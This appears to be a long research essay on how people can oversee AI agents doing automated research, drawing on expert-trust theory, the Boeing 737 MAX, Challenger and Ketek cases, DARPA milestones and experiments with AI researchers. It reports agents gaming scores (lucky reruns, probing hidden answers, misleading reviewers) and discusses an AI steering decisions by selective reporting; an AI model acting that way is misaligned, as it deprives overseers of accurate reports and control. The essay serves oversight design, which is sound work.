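A broadly corrigible AI tries to keep people informed, but it still has to choose what to tell them. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* contrasts an AI that alerts its developers to its flaws with one that answers truthfully when asked but doesn't look for flaws to report. Developers don't have to think of the right question with the first kind, as they do with the second, but they let the AI choose what they hear about.

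To make that choice, the AI has to judge the consequences of reporting each fact. Suppose the summary has room for one more. One candidate has a 50 per cent chance of changing a decision and would save ten hours of work if it did. Another has only a 2 per cent chance but would save 1,000 hours. On average, reporting the first would save five hours and reporting the second would save 20, so the AI should report the second, even though it probably won't change the decision. These estimates depend on predicting what the director will do with each fact and what will follow, and the AI may be wrong about both.

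Two facts measured in hours are easy to compare, but the AI can't rank a delay against a small risk that a safety test is invalid without deciding how much each matters. A summary therefore can't be free of values, but the AI can rank the facts by the director's values instead of its own. When it doesn't know how she would rank them, it can tell her so.

The AI must also report facts that favour a decision it considers mistaken. If it believes that rerunning thirty experiments would be a waste, it can steer people away from a rerun by mentioning only the true facts that count against it. Much as in the 2015 shutdown problem, making the AI indifferent to people's decisions wouldn't solve this, because it may then have no reason to tell them anything. A good summariser has to care whether people are well informed but not what they decide, even when they are deciding whether to retrain it.

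Nobody has shown how to build that combination reliably. The essay on the corrigibility basin discusses Max Harms's proposal to give the AI the ultimate goal of empowering the people it works for without manipulating them. The essay objects that such an AI would still have a strong incentive to allow, or even encourage, certain human mistakes, and that the proposal relies on a strict preference against manipulation to prevent this. It adds that an AI can't report all its own flaws because, like its developers, it has to guess how it will behave in conditions it hasn't met.

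The laboratory's director can leave less to the AI's discretion by listing events it must always report, such as a failed replication or any change to a safety test. She can also ask for a random sample of what it left out of each summary and mark the items she would have wanted to see. The marks would show where the AI's idea of importance differs from hers, and the AI could learn from them. But she can mark only what she recognises as important, so the AI would also learn to leave out whatever she overlooks.

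## Lessons from directing experts whose work one cannot judge

A director who relies on AI to report on its own work has much the same problem as a health minister whose two epidemiologists disagree, or an aviation regulator asked to approve software that its staff didn't write. Such people seldom redo the work. They look for evidence about the experts, decide what the experts must hand over, and try to deter the experts from misleading them. These methods sometimes fail badly, and official inquiries have described a few of the failures in more detail than anyone has yet described what happens inside an AI laboratory.

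### Choosing between experts as a novice

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. His novice has no opinions on the subject that he would rely on, and no time to become an expert himself. Hardwig had called a layman's trust in an expert blind. Goldman accepts that the novice lacks the experts' reasons, but thinks he can still have reasons of his own for believing that one expert's case is better than the other's. He lists five sources of evidence:

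- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records.

A novice can't tell whether most of the statements in an expert's argument are true. He can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman counts this as a modest sign that the first has greater expertise. Goldman is much warier of relying on quick, smooth answers, because coaching can produce them.

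Relying on the number of experts who agree is also risky. Suppose an expert approves a dataset 90 per cent of the time when its labels are right and 30 per cent of the time when they are wrong. If the novice starts at even odds, the expert's approval raises the chance that the labels are right to 75 per cent. Approval from a second expert who is equally reliable and judges independently raises it to 90 per cent. But if the second expert just repeats what the first says, the chance stays at 75 per cent, and ten more followers wouldn't change it. Goldman shows that this can hold even when the follower doesn't always agree. Someone who agrees with the first expert 80 per cent of the time adds no evidence if he is just as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right.

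Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is a follower who picked his guru after comparing several gurus' records. His allegiance reflects some judgement, so it is some evidence. Copies of an AI model haven't chosen one another in this way, so Goldman's conclusion seems more likely to hold for them than for people.

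Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if the novice never learns how she does it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about the whole approach, but agrees that a novice who tries to settle the question himself has even worse prospects.

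These sources lose different amounts of value when the experts are AI systems that share training. Agreement loses the most. If a second copy of a model agrees with the first 95 per cent of the time when the first is right and 85 per cent when it is wrong, its agreement raises the chance that the first is right in the example from 75 per cent to only 77. Arguments keep some value, since an unanswered objection is still a bad sign, but fluency has none, because a language model answers quickly and smoothly even on subjects where it is unreliable.

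An AI's interests are harder to find out about than a human adviser's. A minister can learn who pays an adviser, which Goldman considers among the easier things for a novice to discover. An AI has no employer or shareholding to look up, and any bias it has comes from training. The laboratory knows what it rewarded in training, but not always what the model learned from it. If every available model has the same bias, it won't show up as disagreement between them. Goldman regards bias that runs through a whole field in this way as a harder problem.

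Credentials and track records partly make up for this. A test of one model applies to every identical copy running under the same conditions, whereas a doctor's licence certifies only one doctor. A laboratory can also compile a track record in an afternoon by giving a model thousands of old questions, provided that the answers weren't in its training data. But track records are less useful for judgements that can't be checked in time. Like Goldman's eclipse, a prediction that a training method will work on a larger model becomes easy to check once somebody trains that model. By the time it is easy to check a judgement that a future AI won't scheme, it may be too late to act on the answer.

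### Boeing's changed control system

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before it carries passengers, but it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. A flight-control program on the aircraft, MCAS, pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each of two aircraft triggered MCAS, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

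*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the FAA lost track of the MCAS software. In Boeing's original design, MCAS acted only at high speeds and could move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at lower speeds too. The certification plans still described the earlier version. A few hours after Boeing's managers approved the change, its chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight crew's manual. The official agreed without knowing about the change. The committee couldn't determine whether the pilot knew about it.

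According to The Columbian, the FAA's test pilots learned in the last months of certification that MCAS had become more powerful, but the engineer who recommended handing oversight of the system to Boeing did not know. The agency had originally kept the two relevant safety analyses for itself, but it delegated one in late 2016 and the other in January 2017, two months before it certified the aircraft. Its certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the first crash, and Insurance Journal (2020) reports that some of them had not had a complete view of the system until then.

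Boeing denies hiding anything. It says it told the FAA about MCAS by name for years, called it new, and repeatedly mentioned that its operating range had grown. The test pilots' knowledge partly supports this. But in 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might mean more certification work and more pilot training. Boeing also never shared the results of a 2012 simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to react to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. No rule specifically required the company to share them.

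The most uncomfortable finding for a research laboratory is that people broadly followed the procedure. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had still significantly misunderstood MCAS. In an earlier report, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the inspector general explained that the FAA gave MCAS little emphasis because Boeing had described it as a modification of an existing system that would act only under limited conditions. A director who lets her agents decide how to describe their own changes runs the same risk.

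The inspector general also found that Boeing's system didn't make its delegated checkers independent enough. One of them approved the plan to present MCAS as an addition. Another rightly asked in December 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS malfunction, but the FAA still certified a design that relied on one sensor.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, and its crew of seven died. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the rocket boosters, and hot gas had escaped. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised against launching with the O-rings below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26 degrees.

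The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening from testimony. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, challenged the advice by telephone. They had reason to, since gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75 degrees, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the most worried engineers, said he couldn't quantify his concern. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended the launch, although Boisjoly recalled no engineer speaking in favour of it.

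Lund later explained that the burden of proof had moved without his noticing. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that the boosters were ready to fly. That night Thiokol's staff tried to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't, because no shuttle had flown at such a low temperature.

The launch director and the two most senior shuttle officials in the chain above Marshall heard none of this. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, testified that he considered it an issue for his own level, which had resolved it. He spoke to one of those officials by telephone that night and discussed the ships that would recover the boosters. Those officials also didn't know that a formal launch constraint had been in force since July 1985 because of damage to an O-ring, or that Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. The booster project didn't classify O-ring erosion as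 an anomaly, so it never entered the anomaly log they reviewed. They had several inches of paperwork certifying that the shuttle was ready, none of which mentioned the O-rings.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that the officials who approved the launch would have done so had they known all the facts. Those officials had every reason to say the same afterwards, but the launch director's testimony was fairly specific. He said he would have expected a temperature limit to be in the written launch criteria, and would not have launched below it. The commission also found that NASA had played down the booster joint's problems in earlier briefings to management, even as those problems became more frequent and more severe.

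### Approving drugs without repeating the trials

Drug regulators don't expect to repeat the work they review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rarely runs a trial of a new drug. The company that wants to sell the drug pays for the trials and submits the results, and there is good reason not to take its conclusions on trust. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

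The FDA's first protection is a protocol, which states before the trial whom the company will treat, how, and which outcome will decide whether the drug worked. Without one, a company could measure twenty outcomes and report the best. If the drug does nothing and each outcome independently has a 5 per cent chance of looking like a success, there is a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, chance that at least one will. The company must also hand over data on individual patients so that the agency's statisticians can redo the analysis. Finally, inspectors visit some of the clinics and compare the company's data with the patients' own records.

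These checks caught a serious fraud in a study of about 24,000 patients that tested the safety of the antibiotic Ketek. Inspectors visited the doctor who had enrolled the most patients, more than 400, and found that she had fabricated data. She later went to prison. Visits to other clinics raised further doubts, and the FDA stopped relying on the study. But in January 2003 the agency let an outside advisory committee vote on the drug without telling its members about the problems. The FDA approved Ketek in 2004, relying partly on reports from countries where it was already on sale. After cases of severe liver injury, the agency withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses in 2007. David Ross, a former FDA reviewer, described the affair that year in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

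The inspectors could find the fraud because they had a record that the company hadn't written. Their finding still had to reach the people deciding about the drug, and the FDA did no better than NASA at getting such information to decision-makers.

### Testing the methods on automated research

Fixing the rules before the results arrive is probably the easiest of these methods to transfer to AI research. A laboratory can write down what would count as success, keep the test data where the agents can't reach them, and refuse to change the criterion later. A drug company's analyst who has glimpsed the results can't forget them, but an AI laboratory can give the analysis to a fresh copy of the model that has never seen them.

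The rules also have to cover the number of attempts. An agent can repeat an experiment a hundred times overnight and submit the best run, which a company can't easily do with a trial. Someone must therefore count every run, including the failures. Exploratory work is harder to cover, because researchers often don't know beforehand what they are looking for. They can still explore freely and then confirm what they find in a new experiment whose rules are set in advance.

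Fixed rules also need protection from exceptions. NASA had a rule that should have stopped the shuttle, but one manager waived it six times without his superiors knowing. A laboratory could automatically send each waiver to someone above the person who grants it. Boeing's case suggests a similar rule for changes. If any change to a system's permitted range had automatically reopened its safety analysis, nobody would have had to decide whether going from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees was significant. Automated research allows many such triggers because software can detect when an agent edits a test or gains access to another machine, though they will miss any change that nobody thought to list.

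Using rival experts to check each other transfers less well to AI, because copies of one model share blind spots even if the laboratory rewards one for finding faults in another's work. Models from another developer should help more, though they may have learned from much of the same data. The Challenger case also shows that the burden of proof matters. If a critic must prove that a training run is dangerous before anyone will delay it, the critic will usually lose, for the reason Lund gave. A laboratory can instead require the agents that want to proceed to show that the run is safe, and put this rule in writing before any dispute begins.

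Protecting dissent looks easy with AI at first. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued with their own managers until they saw that nobody was listening. When a NASA manager then asked everyone on the call for further comments, nobody spoke. An AI agent has no job to lose, and a laboratory can ask a hundred copies for their objections separately, without showing any copy the others' answers. If thirty of them object, the director has a rough measure of how finely balanced the model's judgement is, which Boisjoly alone could not provide.

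However, an objection is also less informative when the objector risks nothing by making it. Boisjoly persisted against his employer's wishes, so people could infer that he meant it. An agent's objection may reflect only the wording of the question, and if 10,000 agents each object to something on one day in a hundred, the director receives a hundred objections a day. She needs to know how often such objections are right, which she can estimate by planting faults. She also needs the objections to reach her directly. If another agent summarises them and reports that the concerns have been resolved, she is as uninformed as the officials above Marshall were.

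Access to raw records should work better for AI than it has for people. Boeing revised the internal document containing its pilot's "catastrophic" result six times between 2015 and 2018, and the FAA never saw it. A laboratory can keep every command its agents run and every file they change. The inspectors in the Ketek case depended on records outside the company's control, and a laboratory must likewise store its logs where the agents can't edit them. It can also repeat many AI experiments using only computing power, whereas repeating a drug trial takes years and exposes more patients to risk. Deciding what to check is difficult. The FDA started with the clinic that had enrolled the most patients, and a laboratory could similarly start with the results that later work relies on most, adding some at random so that agents can't predict which ones will be checked.

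Liability for false statements is the safeguard that transfers worst to AI agents. The doctor in the Ketek study went to prison, which presumably deterred other doctors. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay partly because he didn't want to justify the launch to a board of inquiry. Nobody can fine or imprison an AI agent, and training can penalise only the false statements that people detect.

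That leaves the company and its staff. It would be unfair to punish a manager for a false conclusion she could not check, but she could reasonably answer for narrower statements that she can verify, such as that the log is complete, that nobody changed the success criterion, and that she has passed on every objection. Liability must also cover withholding information. Boeing says no rule required it to share the simulator result, and when the FAA reviewed MCAS after the first crash, it identified gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the regulations, according to its draft report.

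### Where each kind of expert is easier to direct

Human experts have separate minds. Thompson and Boisjoly looked at the same data as their managers and weren't persuaded. Each had spent years forming his own judgement, and no manager could reset it. The engineer who asked about a single sensor was a Boeing employee acting on the FAA's behalf, and he asked even though Boeing had a good deal to gain from his silence. A laboratory whose agents all run on one model can't count on any of them to see things differently from the rest.

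People also keep the same identity for a whole career, so an engineer knows that others will later judge her by today's work, whereas a laboratory may replace its AI agents within months. Goldman accepts that a novice can infer that someone trained by a proven expert is probably competent too, but adds that some experts pass on their skill better than others. The inference from a proven model to its successor seems even weaker, because changes in training may have affected the successor's honesty as well as its skill. The laboratory can rerun the old tests on the successor, but only with questions whose answers it already knows.

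When experts work at human speed, their directors have time to catch problems, even if they don't use it. A year passed between Boeing's change to MCAS and the FAA's certificate, during which anyone who compared the new design with the old plans could have found the discrepancy. AI agents might make an equivalent change in the morning and have other agents building on it by the afternoon. Most human oversight depends on a person noticing something during ordinary work, and it becomes much less effective at that speed.

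A director can find out why an AI gave a certain answer more easily than why a human expert did. The commission could only ask Lund, weeks after the accident, why he had changed his mind, and he was still working it out. No one could rerun his decision to test whether he would answer differently as an engineer than as a manager. A laboratory can run that kind of test on a model. Suppose the model recommends delaying a training run in 45 of 50 attempts when its instructions leave out the schedule, and in 20 of 50 when they mention an impatient customer. The technical data are identical, so the pressure almost certainly explains the difference.

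The same method can show whether a recommendation depends on the order of the evidence, on who is asking, or on one doubtful experiment that the laboratory leaves out of half the runs. No minister or regulator has been able to cross-examine experts this well, and the method takes little technical knowledge because the director only has to compare the answers. But she has to decide what to vary, and if all fifty runs contain the same mistake whatever she changes, their consistency will look like a reason to trust them.

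## Steering by goals and milestones instead of reviewing each result

A director who can't judge each of her agents' results may still be able to decide what the research should achieve and how she would recognise success. If she does so before the work starts, she can leave the individual experiments to the agents and examine the programme only at points she has chosen. The method has five steps:

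1. The director writes down the aim and the limits, such as a computing budget and the systems that agents may not touch.
2. She divides the aim into milestones and fixes a test for each, including the score that counts as a pass.
3. The agents work towards the next milestone however they like, within the limits.
4. At the milestone, someone other than the agents runs the test, and people review the result.
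5. They continue, redirect the work or stop it.

In the programme with the mislabelled dataset, a milestone might require the new training method to beat the old one by five points on fresh examples labelled by outsiders. A method that only looked good because of the wrong labels would then fail, even if nobody had noticed the errors. But the method would pass if the test examples came from the same faulty dataset.

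The planner who read only headline results worked in a similar way, but he checked a result closely only when it disappointed him. With a milestone, pleasing results get the same check as disappointing ones.

### How DARPA manages research

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, manages outside scientists by setting goals and checking milestones. It assesses every proposed programme using the *Heilmeier Catechism*, eight questions written by George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977. The first seven cover the objective (stated without jargon), current practice and its limits, what is new, who would benefit, the risks, the cost and the time needed. The last is what mid-term and final "exams" will check for success.

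DARPA projects typically run for four to six years, according to *The DARPA Model*, a book of essays about the agency. A programme manager writes in the book that research teams have to meet milestones for a programme to continue. DARPA also funds several teams with different ideas and learns which ones work, so the manager doesn't have to know beforehand who is right. The same manager warns newcomers that people never contradict someone with money to give out. A test fixed in advance gives the manager at least one result that doesn't depend on anyone's wish to please.

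DARPA's tests are more than a formality, because most programmes fail them. Aerospace America reports that the agency's director, Stephen Winchell, said about 70 per cent of programmes don't meet their metrics. He was explaining why DARPA had cancelled Liberty Lifter, a project to build a large cargo aircraft. We can't tell from this figure how many of the other programmes DARPA stopped, and some of the metrics may have been too ambitious.

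A quarterly review schedule that suits a human team would be too slow for AI agents. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, nine agents did 800 hours of work in five days. At that pace, they would do about 14,600 hours in three months, or roughly seven years of one person's work, and could build much of it on an error before anyone checked. A laboratory should therefore schedule reviews by the amount of work done, or by how much other work depends on the results, rather than by the calendar.

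### Management by exception

Managing by exception means that people step in only when something goes outside its expected limits. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, put this near the top of a scale in *Steps of AI Adoption* (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues quote. He wrote in July that Anthropic was on step 3 and pushing towards step 4. At step 3, people already manage the automated development process only by exception. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run, Claude starts most of them, and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception." Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither step includes a check that people understand the work.

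People review the work at each milestone even if nothing seems wrong. If they review only exceptions, they depend on an alarm. Nobody sets an alarm for a fault they haven't thought of, so the wrong labels could go unnoticed as long as the results stayed within the expected range. The two methods work better together, with alarms for urgent problems between milestones.

Steering by intent also requires people to write the intent. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* recommends a software development workflow in which each stage ends with a document that starts the next. When deployed software goes outside a set limit, the workflow generates the next statement of intent. Unless a person reads that statement before agents act on it, people are only monitoring the work, not steering it.

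### One score and nine agents

The April experiment is a good test of steering by goals because people set a goal and a scoring rule and left the rest to the agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored each method of training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision by the share of the performance gap it closed. If the weak model gets 60 per cent right and the strong model gets 80 per cent after training on correct answers, a method that reaches 75 per cent scores 0.75.

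The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Both models were small, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The human researchers scored 0.23 by tuning four known methods. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that each started with a different and deliberately vague direction, scored 0.97 at a cost of about $22 per agent-hour.

The agents did better when people let them choose their own method than when people prescribed a sequence of steps, though this comes from development runs that the researchers didn't validate at full scale. Without different starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that even then they scored almost three times as high as the people had.

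The agents also gamed the score in ways the researchers had not predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so some tried many random starting points for training, kept the model that happened to score best and trained the next one from it. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a mathematics task, one agent ignored the weak model and had the strong one choose the most common answer, which was usually right. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. Limiting submissions suppressed the cheating only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours.

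The result of 0.97 therefore needed a test that the agents hadn't practised on. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which could be noise, and they suspect that their own implementation was at fault. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the 0.97 method would have done.

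A laboratory whose only milestone was a high score on the chat task would have declared success. If a second milestone had required a gain on a production model, the laboratory would have found the problem with one more trial.

### Ten alignment failures

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a larger experiment with stronger protections, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

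The agents submitted a trained model rather than a list of answers, and never saw the test questions. Their score was the geometric mean of their results on three to five benchmarks. An agent that closed 80 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and none of it on two others would average 27 per cent but score zero, so agents had to improve on every benchmark. Another benchmark stayed hidden from them. Before each run, an AI monitor read the code and checked it against a description that the agent could not change after seeing the results.

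The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). In all ten cases, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they did better almost everywhere in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour from another.

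Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so a full run for one failure cost up to $960, plus the cost of the chips. The 28 human researchers in the comparison earned $150 an hour and had up to eight hours per idea, so each idea cost up to $1,200. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest because it favours the agents, which could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the people had to submit each idea without trying it.

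An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by luck. In ten, it used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some runs fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it targeted, because of a lucky rerun. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents and may share its blind spots, so the true rate could be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning.

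In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But Petri supplied both the score that guided the work and the final result, so this trial lacked the main experiment's separate test. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether any of the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

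### More attempts make a test easier to pass

A milestone that is hard for a human team may be trivial for agents because they can try so many times. Suppose an attempt's score is its true quality plus noise, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The best score among n attempts is then √2 × m on average, where m is the average highest value among n draws from that distribution. On average, half of this score is quality and half is luck, so it overstates the winner's quality by m/√2.

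| Attempts | m | Winner's average score | True quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

It is reasonable to let agents try more often, since the winner of 1,000 attempts is still better than the winner of ten, but more attempts make a fixed pass mark easier to reach. If a milestone requires a score of 3, a single attempt has a 1.7 per cent chance of passing. Ten attempts have about a 16 per cent chance of producing at least one pass, and 1,000 attempts produce about 17 passes on average. This is another reason to count every run.

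Testing the winner again on fresh data removes the overstatement, because its luck doesn't carry over. The winner of 1,000 attempts would score about 2.3 the second time. This works only if the agents can't use the second score to try again.

A second test of the same kind won't reveal an error that comes from the benchmark itself. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents use a single benchmark to improve resistance to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack a model. The winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent, where the negative figure means it did worse than no training.

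The top method on a leaderboard may also be little better than a middling one. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, a middling method 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, and the small models may have reached the limit of what training could do. But if the pattern holds, a laboratory could stop the search earlier and use the computing power for a different test.

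### What the score leaves out

A high score can mislead even without noise, because rewarding measured work can draw effort away from work that nobody measures. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1991. In a simple version of their argument, an employee has two tasks, and how tired he gets depends only on the total time he works. The employer pays a bonus for the first task but can't measure the second. However small the bonus, the employee spends all his time on the first task, because time on the second earns him nothing extra. If the employer needs both tasks done, she may do better to pay a fixed salary and no bonus, provided he will still do a reasonable amount of work. Holmström and Milgrom gave the example of teachers who are paid more when pupils' test scores rise, and who may neglect whatever the tests leave out.

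An AI agent doesn't get tired or receive a salary, but its computing time is limited, and in these experiments the score guided how it used that time. In a possible example from the August study, agents earned a higher score for safer models, but those models only had to avoid failing three tests of general ability. A method failed if the likely range of its result (the 95 per cent confidence interval) was entirely below the untrained model's.

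An appendix to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), an earlier version of the study, reports that the ability to follow instructions fell in all ten winning models, and by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. The models still passed the check because it reliably catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these falls could be due to chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten models would fall only about once in 1,000 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because several of the runs started from the same model and shared its baseline score.

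This could have happened without the agents intending it. If some methods gain safety by giving up a little ability, a search for the highest safety score will tend to pick those that give up as much as the check allows. The rule also passed a method unless the test could show harm, much as Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe the night before the launch. A stricter rule would pass a method only if the test showed that any loss was below, say, three points. That would take many more test questions, because halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many.

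Scoring several goals together, as the geometric mean does, stops agents from neglecting one measured goal for another, but it doesn't protect goals that nobody measures. A whole programme can neglect such goals if a laboratory funds only research with a clear test. Holmström and Milgrom's fixed salary suggests a partial remedy. The laboratory could set aside some people and computing power for questions without a score, with funding that doesn't depend on milestones.

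### Who writes the tests

A fair objection is that steering by goals and milestones only moves the problem to whoever writes the tests. Wen and colleagues largely agree, and expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations.

Moving the problem still helps, because the number of tests depends on the number of aims, not on how much the agents produce. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 answers from a model. With four to six benchmarks for each failure, that comes to between 200 and 300 items, whether agents submit 150 methods or 15,000.

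A mistake in a test affects every result that relies on it, and the more attempts agents make, the more likely they are to find the mistake. Test writers will therefore have to correct their tests as they go. The laboratory can still keep the rule that tests are set in advance if it records each change and runs all earlier attempts through the new version, including the ones that failed.

People can also check a test against known cases. For a deception test, researchers could train one model to deceive, leave a similar one alone, and see whether the test tells them apart. As with planted errors, this covers only the kinds of deception the researchers thought of.

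The objection is strongest when the agents also write the tests, or when nobody at the laboratory can tell a good test from a bad one. The director still has the right to stop the programme at each milestone, but the agents then have a lot of control over whether she will want to.

### Choosing what to test and what to read

Some research aims are much easier to turn into tests than others, and even the easy ones leave people something to judge.

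| Aim | Possible test | What people still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Make training code faster | Time it, with fixed correctness checks | Whether the checks cover everything important |
| Prove a theorem | Run a proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what they intended |
| Reduce a known failure | Use several benchmarks, a hidden one and an audit | Whether the tests resemble real use |
| Find hidden flaws in a model | Plant some and count how many the method finds | Whether real flaws resemble the planted ones |
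| Predict what will work on a larger model | Record the prediction, then train the model | Whether it is safe to wait for the answer |

Finding a new kind of failure doesn't fit in the table. Chen and colleagues note that agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it. They add that some failures may appear only when an AI works for days, so each test would take far longer than the half-hour training runs in their experiment. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, which are easier to test. No test can replace judgement on a fuzzy question, such as whether all the evidence together makes a model safe to deploy. A laboratory can set a date for answering the question and decide beforehand what evidence it wants to see, but people still have to read that evidence and argue about it.

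Even where good tests exist, people should read the winning method before other work builds on it. In the August study, that meant reading ten of 1,601 methods, each with a written description that the monitor had compared with the code. Wen and colleagues found that understanding their agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect the methods to become harder to understand if laboratories reward agents only for results, and suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow.

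The tests deserve the same attention, as does anything that many projects share, such as a dataset or the scoring program. A surprisingly good result should get a closer look than an ordinary one. At each milestone, people also need to check separately that the agents kept to the limits, since the score may not reflect a violation. For example, a model that breaks into a real company's systems during a cybersecurity exercise may still earn full marks.

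## Limiting output and testing human understanding

Good tests let people skip most of the reading, but somebody still has to understand the methods, datasets and tests that later work relies on. A laboratory can make that easier by having its agents produce less. It can also refuse to build on work until the people responsible for it show they understand it.

### A cap that ignores content

Any limit on output needs a rule for what gets through, and Naito sees a dilemma if that rule depends on quality. If an AI decides which work deserves review, its mistakes determine what people see, but if people decide, they spend the time the limit was meant to save. His "Flow-by-Flow" proposal, written for institutions such as patent offices and journals, therefore relies only on counts, without judging content.

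The institution first fixes how many hours its reviewers will spend each week, say 100. They take submissions in order, review each one properly, and carry over whatever they don't reach. Because the cap applies to hours, reviewers make fewer decisions in a week of difficult submissions instead of rushing them. Naito cites evidence that rushing makes reviews worse. Patent examiners who get less time per application after a promotion search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

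The institution also scores each submission by how much work it will probably cause:

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

Each x is a count, such as pages, patent claims or references, divided by the median for older submissions. The weights w come from records of how long past reviews took. If every weight is 1, an application with twice the median number of pages, claims and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the median pages but a fifth of the median claims and references scores 10. Without the max(1, x) terms, it would score 0.4, because the low counts would cancel the high one.

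Naito counts several features because people get around a limit on any one of them. For example, after the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

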